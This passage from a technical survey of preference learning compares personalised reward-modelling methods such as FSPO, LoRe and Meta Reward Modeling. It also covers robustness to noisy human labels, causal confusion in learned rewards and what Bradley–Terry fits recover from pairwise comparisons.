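Adapting the model to a new person takes one pass through the encoder and no further training. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over $z$, which gives a measure of uncertainty about the person that can be used to choose questions.

With this approach, the size of the learned reward differences can vary widely between people, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a separate problem, how much to rely on $z$. Its reward model gives $z$ more influence when the person's answers show a clear preference.

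The original tests of VPL covered three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks. Singh and colleagues object that VPL was tested on very few artificial users, for example one who wanted helpful answers and one who wanted honest ones. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison on the 84 simulated people, VPL's win rate was 78% after 5 answers and 80% after both 10 and 20. It did as well as PReF with the fewest answers but improved little with more.

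### In-context conditioning: earlier choices go into the input

In-context methods train a model to infer people's preferences from earlier choices in its input. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the answers of many groups of people. At each step, the transformer learns to predict a random part of one group's answers from the rest. After training, it can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. The method was designed for groups, but it can use one person's answers instead.

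Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), by Singh and colleagues, trains the language model itself. The model's prompt contains several of a person's earlier choices and a new question, and a contrastive loss such as IPO or DPO makes the answer that person preferred more likely. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the person based on their choices, then uses that description to answer.

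Singh and colleagues generated over a million preferences with language models because collecting enough from real people would be too expensive. They found that the simulated people had to be both varied and consistent. If a simulated person's description doesn't mention diet, for example, the AI judge might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and steakhouses in the next. When a description didn't settle a choice, the program picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description. This reduced the entropy of the judge's labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where 0.69 would mean both answers were equally likely.

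Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on open-ended questions with up to 1,500 simulated people. An AI judge preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when FSPO first wrote a description of the person. The original model scored 90.9% when given each person's true description. The researchers then recruited 50 real people, who labelled a few pairs and compared answers to 11 other questions. These participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time.

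### Meta-learned starting weights

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which combines factorisation with MAML. It again represents each person as a list of weights on base rewards, here only two. Training adjusts both the starting weights and the base rewards, and one gradient step then fits the weights to a new person.

The method also pays more attention to people it predicts badly. If $L_i$ is the loss on person $i$'s remaining answers after adaptation, the program multiplies that loss by

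$$\text{logistic}\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the median loss in the current batch and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the median is 0.6, a person with a loss of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.646, and one with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.354. Ignoring the easier half completely worked less well.

Cai and colleagues trained on half of 1,287 people from PRISM, a dataset of real people's feedback on conversations with language models, and adapted to the other half using about three conversations per person. Accuracy on the new people was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for one shared reward model. Building the method on a newer reward model raised accuracy to 65.2%. Removing meta-learning, which sets the starting weights, lowered accuracy to 63.1%, a larger drop than removing any other part they tested.

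### DITTO: comparisons from a person's own writing

DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses demonstrations instead of choices. A person supplies a few examples of the text they want, and DITTO treats each one as better than the language model's answers to the same prompt. Five demonstrations and ten model answers to each prompt would give 50 pairs for a loss such as DPO, although these pairs contain no more information about the person than the five demonstrations do.

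Unlike the methods above, DITTO needs no data from other people. But the person has to do more work, writing or correcting text instead of choosing between two answers. Singh and colleagues consider explicit corrections expensive and often impractical to collect on a large scale.

### How the methods compare

The table summarises the tests. Accuracy is the share of a new person's other choices that the model predicts correctly. A win rate is how often people or an AI judge prefer the personalised answer to an unpersonalised one.

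| Method | People in the training data | New people | Answers per new person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 84 simulated, some held out for testing | Simulated | 10 | 83% win rate |
| PReF | The same simulated dataset | 28 real | 15 | 67% win rate |
| LoRe | 1,000 simulated | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93–96% accuracy |
| LoRe | 20 real | 20 real | 50 | 66–67% accuracy |
| LoRe | 643 real | 643 real | About 4 | 71.0% accuracy |
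| FSPO | Up to 1,500 simulated | 50 real | A few | 68% win rate |
| VPL, tested by Cai and colleagues | About 640 real | About 640 real | About 3 conversations | 64.0% accuracy |
| Group preference optimisation, tested by Cai and colleagues | About 640 real | About 640 real | About 3 conversations | 64.2% accuracy |
| Meta Reward Modeling | About 640 real | About 640 real | About 3 conversations | 64.9–65.2% accuracy |

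LoRe's 71.0% on PRISM is the most striking result with real people, but it may not replicate. Bose and colleagues report that a shared reward model reached 61.0% on the same new people, 10 points lower. When Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM, it reached only 63.1%, about a point below their shared model. Both teams averaged over 20 random splits, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between their LoRe results. Cai and colleagues may have tuned LoRe less carefully because it competes with their own method, but the cause is unclear.

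The teams also got different results for VPL. Bose and colleagues found that it improved little with extra answers, but in Cai and colleagues' tests its accuracy rose steadily as answers were added.

Personalisation helped more on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, where each of 20 new people gave 50 answers. In Cai and colleagues' tests with 100 answers from each training person, Meta Reward Modeling reached 69.0% when built on the same reward model as the other methods, compared with 68.6% for LoRe and 67.8% for the shared model. These gains are still small compared with those on simulated people.

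### How much comes from the person's own answers?

A personalised model can beat an ordinary one because it fits the person or because it fits what most people like. In FSPO's test on simulated people, a model trained with IPO on everyone's preferences, without any personal information, had a win rate of 72.4% over the original model. The personal examples raised this to 82.6%. The 50 real participants did not compare FSPO with the IPO model, so FSPO's 68% win rate with them doesn't show how much the examples helped.

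Peng and colleagues measured the two parts separately. Their method describes a new person as a mixture of the earlier participants. All start with the same weight, and each answer the new person gives raises the weight of those who would probably have answered the same way. For example, if two earlier participants had predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of giving the new person's answer, their weights would change from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. To predict a choice between two new screens, the method finds similar pairs in the earlier data and combines the participants' answers using these weights.

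The researchers tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as new. Accuracy was 61.1% before the person answered anything and 62.1% after eight well-chosen answers. A general model for judging screens scored 56.5%, so most of the improvement over it came from what the other 19 people had in common.

In a second study, 12 new people each gave eight answers and then compared screens generated for them. Screens selected by the method won 60% of their comparisons, while those selected by a language model that had read the person's description of their taste won 51%. This suggests that choices can convey something that descriptions leave out, but the study didn't include a version that gave all earlier participants equal weight.

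A more direct test would show each participant one answer fitted to them and another fitted to somebody else. PReF's study with volunteers did not do this, and neither did those of FSPO and Peng and colleagues, so each win rate may partly reflect answers that almost anyone would prefer.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can tell what suits a particular person. In each pair of answers, one follows that person's rubric (a list of what they want) and the other violates it. Most other benchmarks of reward models test general quality, and a model can do well on them by recognising good writing.

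The benchmark's scores predicted a reward model's usefulness in practice significantly better than existing benchmarks' scores did, both when the reward model picked the best of several answers and when PPO used it to train a language model. Such evidence matters for methods like Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues tested only on predicting choices, not on writing answers.

However, a rubric covers only what someone has put into words. In Peng and colleagues' second study, some people who said they liked minimal screens chose a denser one when the extra information made browsing easier. A reward model that matched their stated preference perfectly could still score the wrong screen higher.

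### People unlike those in training

Factorisation assumes that a few base rewards can describe everyone. If they cover only detail and formality, they miss the main preference of someone who wants funny answers. As with a frozen encoder, more comparisons from that person can't add what is missing.

Adding base rewards makes such gaps less likely, but each base reward adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per person on PRISM conversations labelled by simulated people, PReF gained little from more than six base rewards. Meta Reward Modeling gained little from more than two on the original PRISM. These numbers may be small because a method can't learn anything more complicated from so few answers per person, so they don't show that people's tastes are simple.

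Most of the tests don't challenge the assumption, because they split one dataset at random, so the new people resemble those in training. Simulated people may also be more alike than real ones. Singh and colleagues regenerated their data if the simulated people disagreed too much, so that the model could transfer what it learned from one to another.

The test with movie reviews comes closer. In training, simulated people had a preference about either tone or length. Some of the new people combined the two, for example by wanting reviews that were both positive and long. With eight examples per person, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the kinds of people in training and 73.6% for these combinations. Even new combinations of familiar preferences were harder to fit, and a completely new preference would probably be harder still.

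PReF's volunteers also differed from its training data, which was simulated. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that some volunteers were indifferent to the personalised answers because the base rewards covered too few traits.

A method can have good average accuracy and still do badly for some people. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling averaged only 37.9% accuracy for the worst tenth of new people, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these low scores may be due to chance. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still score about 37%. Testing the lowest-scoring people on more pairs would show whether their tastes are really unusual. The method gives hard cases extra weight during training, but this made little difference to the worst tenth, who scored 37.2% without it.

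### Tastes that change

People's preferences also change over time, and the same person may want different things at work and at home. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed preferences. They add that existing benchmarks mainly record preferences at one point in time, so testing how well a method adapts to changes would require new data.

PReF fits its weights to all of a person's answers equally, so it can be slow to adapt when their preferences change. Suppose a person answers 15 similar questions in favour of detail and then starts to prefer brevity. After five new answers in favour of brevity, a model fitted to all 20 gives brevity a probability of about 0.25. The prediction would reach 0.5 only after 15 new answers.

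Keeping only the latest ten answers would bring the prediction to 0.5 after five new ones. But it would also discard useful answers from people whose tastes haven't changed, and the method has few answers to begin with. Refitting a short list of weights takes little computation, so a developer could compare the fit to recent answers with the fit to all of them and ask the person new questions when the two differ.

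In-context methods could in principle learn to give recent choices more weight, but the training data would have to include people whose preferences changed, and the model's input would have to include the order of their answers. *Group Preference Optimization* describes a version of its transformer designed to ignore the order of the examples. That version couldn't distinguish between a switch from detail to brevity and the reverse.

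## Do the reported savings hold with real people and in new situations?

Researchers have measured most of these savings with scripted teachers, on standard tasks, and in the situations used for training. All three choices can make a method look better than it would be in practice. Real people make mistakes, an agent can do well on some standard tasks without learning any preferences, and a reward model that predicts answers well can still be wrong about behaviour that nobody compared.

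### Teachers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared the usual scripted teacher, which they call the Oracle, with several less reliable ones. Most of them follow a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,(r^1_t - r^2_t)\right)$$

Here $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of two clips with $H$ steps each. A large $\beta$ makes the teacher consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher give the most weight to the end of a clip.

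| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher sum |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random by the formula with $\beta = 1$, so it picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the sums differ by 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, which puts 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little |
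| Equal | Calls a tie if the two sums are close |

The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. If the agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, the Equal teacher calls a tie between two 50-step clips whose point totals differ by less than 2.5.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and a rebuilt version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong answer, but they often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. The 2017 correction for random answers barely helped against mistakes. On Quadruped-walk, ties and skipped questions led to better results than the Oracle's forced choices, which supports giving people a "can't tell" button.

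Methods that need fewer answers can be more sensitive to wrong ones. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained several methods with five error rates of up to 30%. The table gives averages over these rates and ten runs, using the return for Walker and Quadruped and the success rate for the other tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
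| PEBBLE | 692 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| SURF | 211 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| RUNE | 584 | 153 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 537 | 140 | 43% | 15% | 6% |
| RIME | 838 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |

SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net are all meant to need fewer answers than PEBBLE, but all three did worse than PEBBLE on every task in the table. The gaps on Sweep Into were small compared with the variation between runs. With perfect answers, Meta-Reward-Net matched or beat PEBBLE on the four tasks where Cheng and colleagues compared them. SURF may do worse because it trains on its own predictions.

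RIME, Cheng and colleagues' method, looks for wrong answers by comparing each one with the reward model's prediction. If the model gave an answer the probability $p$, RIME trains on the answer when $-\ln p$ is below a moving threshold, reverses it when $p$ is below 0.001, and otherwise leaves it out. This requires a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME first trains the model to predict PEBBLE's exploration reward.

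Wrong answers can still reduce performance despite filtering. With 10,000 answers on Button Press, RIME's success rate was 99.9% when 10% of the answers were wrong and 38.8% when 30% were. Doubling the answers to 20,000 raised the success rate at 30% wrong to 80.0%. One reason more answers are needed is that each carries less information when errors are more likely. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits, and one with a 30% chance carries at most 0.12.

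### How real people compare

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students from unrelated subjects to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips. The students knew only the goal. Almost 40% of their answers disagreed with a backflip reward written by experts, compared with 10% in B-Pref. RIME learned to do repeated backflips from 100 of these answers, while PEBBLE learned much less.

If those disagreements had been random, 100 answers would have carried only about 3 bits. RIME's success suggests that they weren't random. The students may have disagreed with the program mainly about clips that were almost equally good, or they may have valued something that the written reward left out. In 2017, human answers had produced a more elegant flip than a hand-written reward did, so a person who disagrees with a scripted teacher is not always wrong.

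The trials with people described in earlier sections had mixed results. Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learned reward model tolerated some wrong answers, CPL's results varied between datasets, and personalised language models performed worse with real people than with simulated ones.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected answers on a larger scale. Crowd workers labelled recordings from 30 tasks, totalling more than 15 million steps, and the researchers filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones. Policies trained on the remaining answers performed about as well as those trained on carefully designed rewards. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kim and others, which found that expert and scripted labels often disagreed.

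This evidence best addresses doubts about scripted teachers, because it shows that ordinary people's answers can work across many tasks. But counting only the answers left after filtering understates the human effort, and the answers may contribute little to success on recorded behaviour.

### Recordings that make the reward unnecessary

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in standard sets of recordings with zero or another constant. On many of these sets, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward, so a high score on such a task doesn't show that a method has learned what people prefer.

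Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with rewards of zero and even with the true rewards multiplied by −1. This happens because many offline algorithms use pessimism to avoid actions that the recordings don't cover. This gives the agent an incentive to stay close to recorded behaviour in the long run, which Li calls a survival instinct. If most of the recorded behaviour is good, staying close to it is enough.

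Suppose every recording shows a robot walking right along a corridor, and the true reward is 1 for each step to the right. A pessimistic algorithm might assign a reward of −2 to any step to the left, because the recordings contain none. The table shows that the robot walks right under all three rewards.

| Reward used in training | Step to the right | Step to the left |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −2 |
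| Zero everywhere | 0 | −2 |
| Reversed reward | −1 | −2 |

The problem mainly affects methods that learn from fixed recordings. It doesn't explain PEBBLE's results, because agents that learn by trial and error are sensitive to their reward. But it makes scores on recordings of Hopper and Walker harder to interpret, including those of OPPO, IPL and CPL. For example, the recordings may explain why OPPO still did well on Hopper with far fewer labels.

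A researcher can separate the effect of the answers from that of the recordings by training policies on the same recordings, with the same algorithm and settings, and changing only the reward.

| Reward used in training | Expected score if the task depends on preferences |
|---|---|
| True reward | High |
| Learned from people's answers | Close to the score with the true reward |
| Constant | Much lower |
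| Learned from randomly shuffled answers | Much lower |
| Learned from reversed answers | Lowest |

Suppose the true reward leads to a score of 96, the learned reward to 95 and the constant reward to 92. The answers account for at most 3 points, which may be less than the variation between runs. If the three scores are 80, 60 and 10, the answers account for 50 of the 70 points that a perfect reward could add. CPL has no learned reward to replace with a constant, so its control would use shuffled or reversed answers. A claim about savings also needs results with different numbers of answers, since a method that scores 95 with 100 answers hasn't saved anything if it scores 92 with none.

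Shin and colleagues address their own criticism by keeping only the tasks on which a constant reward clearly fails. The recordings for these tasks tend to vary widely in quality or to have been made for several tasks. They also designed new tasks, including one in which a simulated robot should circle a maze anticlockwise. The recordings for this task show only trips between random points, with no complete lap. With a small number of human comparisons, their method, OPRL, learned to join parts of these trips into endless laps. Copying the recordings would not have produced this behaviour, so the task is much better evidence that the comparisons mattered.

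### Two features that always occur together

Even when a task does depend on preferences, several rewards may fit the answers. Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two boxes, but in every comparison the larger box is red and the smaller one is blue. A reward model gives weight $w_1$ to being large and weight $w_2$ to being red. The person always prefers the clip with the large red box. Because the larger box is always the red one, the model's predictions for these comparisons depend only on $w_1 + w_2$. The table shows three models that fit the answers equally well.

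| $w_1$ (large) | $w_2$ (red) | Large red preferred to small blue | Large blue preferred to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The last model would send the robot to the small red box. A thousand more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't rule this model out, but one between a large blue box and a small red one would be strong evidence against it. Training without that evidence still produces one of these models, and it may be one that relies on colour, because colour is easier to detect in an image.

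Researchers call this causal confusion because the model relies on a feature that accompanies the cause of the preference but isn't the cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related error in the video game CoinRun. Because the coin is always on the right, an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether using many comparisons prevents the problem. They trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained policies on those rewards.

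| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Good recordings happened to contain slightly faster movement, so the reward model partly rewarded speed, and the policy spun the arm far faster than in any recording. In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned that a smaller signed distance to the mouth was better. That distance becomes negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head. In both tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than one trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward, not the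 policy training.

The number of comparisons overstates how much behaviour they covered. It equals the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, which suggests the program compared the same trajectories many times. The test comparisons also came from the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons, so testing on them couldn't reveal the error. High accuracy on held-out answers is the main evidence for several few-shot methods, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy.

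Wrong labels also made the confusion worse. When Tien and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels, the reward model still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the policies did much worse. Removing irrelevant inputs helped greatly in the reaching task. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply once the reward model received an input that directly recorded whether the arm had scratched the itch.

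Asking people new questions during training, as the 2017 method did, is a natural remedy because a person would soon see the spinning arm and reject it.

### Adding a reason to each choice

A person can also remove the ambiguity by explaining the choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, propose ReCouPLe, which learns from a choice together with a short reason such as "the cube is larger". It works in four steps:

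1. A language model whose weights stay fixed turns the task description and the reason into two lists of numbers, $\theta$ and $\psi$.
2. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into an embedding $\phi$ of the same length. The trajectory's reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$.
3. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder at right angles to it. This also splits the reward into $r_\parallel$, which comes from the stated reason, and $r_\perp$, which comes from everything else.
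4. Training adjusts the encoder so that $r_\parallel$ alone predicts the choice.

The main version, ReCouPLe-EC, also requires $r_\perp$ to be similar for both trajectories. Leaving out a term that stops the reason from taking over the whole reward, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{logistic}\left(r_\parallel^+ - r_\parallel^-\right) + \lambda\left(r_\perp^+ - r_\perp^-\right)^2,$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected trajectories.

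Suppose the stated reason for a preference is size. The preferred trajectory has a reward of $r_\parallel = 2$ from size and $r_\perp = 3$ from everything else, while the rejected one has 1 and 0. An ordinary reward model compares the totals, 5 and 1, and predicts the choice with probability 0.982, so further training barely changes it. ReCouPLe predicts the choice from size alone, with probability 0.731, and penalises the squared difference in the remainder, which is 9. Training therefore widens the difference in reward from size and shrinks the difference from everything else, including colour.

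The researchers tested this with two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the test swapped the colours. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the learned reward favoured the correct trajectory, averaged over tasks. The third column gives results for a simpler method that adds a separate loss for the reason but doesn't split the reward.

| Input and number of training tasks | No reasons | Reasons without the split | ReCouPLe-EC |
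|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and other state data, 2 tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Positions and other state data, 4 tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Images, 2 tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Images, 4 tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

Reasons helped most with images, where colour is an easy shortcut. With state data from four tasks, the gain was only 1.4 points, perhaps because the model had already learned from tasks with opposite colours that colour was unreliable.

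ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every choice. When the task was to pick up the larger cube and the model was given state data, accuracy after the swap was 82.0% with reasons for all pairs, 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of them, and 54.0% for an ordinary reward model. Adding comparisons without reasons brought little improvement, as the example with boxes suggests. In a separate test, a reward model trained with reasons on three other robot-arm tasks predicted preferences on a new one with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 54.7% without reasons.

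Better rewards also led to better policies, which beat simple imitation of the recordings. That comparison partly controls for the benchmark problem.

The evidence is weaker for real people. A program made the choices and supplied the reasons, so in the cube tasks every reason named exactly the feature that mattered. People may give vague explanations, mention only one of several reasons or misjudge their own motives. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect. Explaining a choice also takes longer than clicking on one, and the study didn't measure whether that time would be better spent on a few comparisons with the colours swapped.

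### What comparisons recover when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Reasons can help choose among rewards that fit the answers, but sometimes no reward fits. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score, so it can't represent circular preferences. These can arise in a group even if each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three items A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

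Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in such cases, training with unlimited data finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The result can therefore depend on which questions the developer asks. The table shows the best fit to the three people's choices for two sets of questions.

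| | A preferred to B | B preferred to C | C preferred to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Fit if all pairs are equally common | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fit if A and B meet eight times as often as each other pair | 64% | 43% | 43% |

In the last row, the model predicts the wrong majority for two of the three pairs. More answers in the same proportions would only make these predictions more certain. This matters for active query selection because it asks about some pairs more often than others.

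In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the average error in predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons when the Bradley–Terry model was correct. When the model was wrong, the error was still 6.6 points, although the learned scores were close to the best it allows.

The paper also gives a condition under which the model is correct. It holds if, for a given prompt, the process that produces the preferred answer is independent of the one that produces the rejected answer. The score is then

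$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that $y$ appears as the preferred and as the rejected answer. An answer that appears four times as often among preferred answers as among rejected ones has a score of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. RLCD comes close to this condition, because it writes its better and worse answers separately from two prompts. But the score then measures how the two prompts differ, which may not be what people want. Developers who make the preferred answer by editing the rejected one may break the condition.

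A correct model still isn't enough if the comparisons leave out what matters later. In the example with boxes, the Bradley–Terry model can fit every recorded choice perfectly and still pick the wrong box. Pukdee and colleagues measure this gap with a quantity called connectivity:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f - g)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could learn. The numerator measures how much they disagree about the compared pairs, and the denominator measures how much they differ on the items on which the developer will use the reward. The bound on the learned reward's error is proportional to $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$. If $f$ rewards only size and $g$ only colour, they agree on every recorded pair of boxes, so connectivity is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Adding pairs with the colours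 swapped makes connectivity positive.

Accuracy also depends on the margin, the difference between two items' scores, because a small error can reverse a close comparison. The researchers measured both quantities on four public datasets for language models. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers, using new labels from another reward model.

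| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to higher accuracy than the two datasets above it despite its smaller margin, probably because its comparisons are more like the test questions. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety. With the same number of labels, the choice of dataset changed accuracy by 8 points. A developer can calculate connectivity before relying on a reward model, but needs examples of the situations in which the model will be used.
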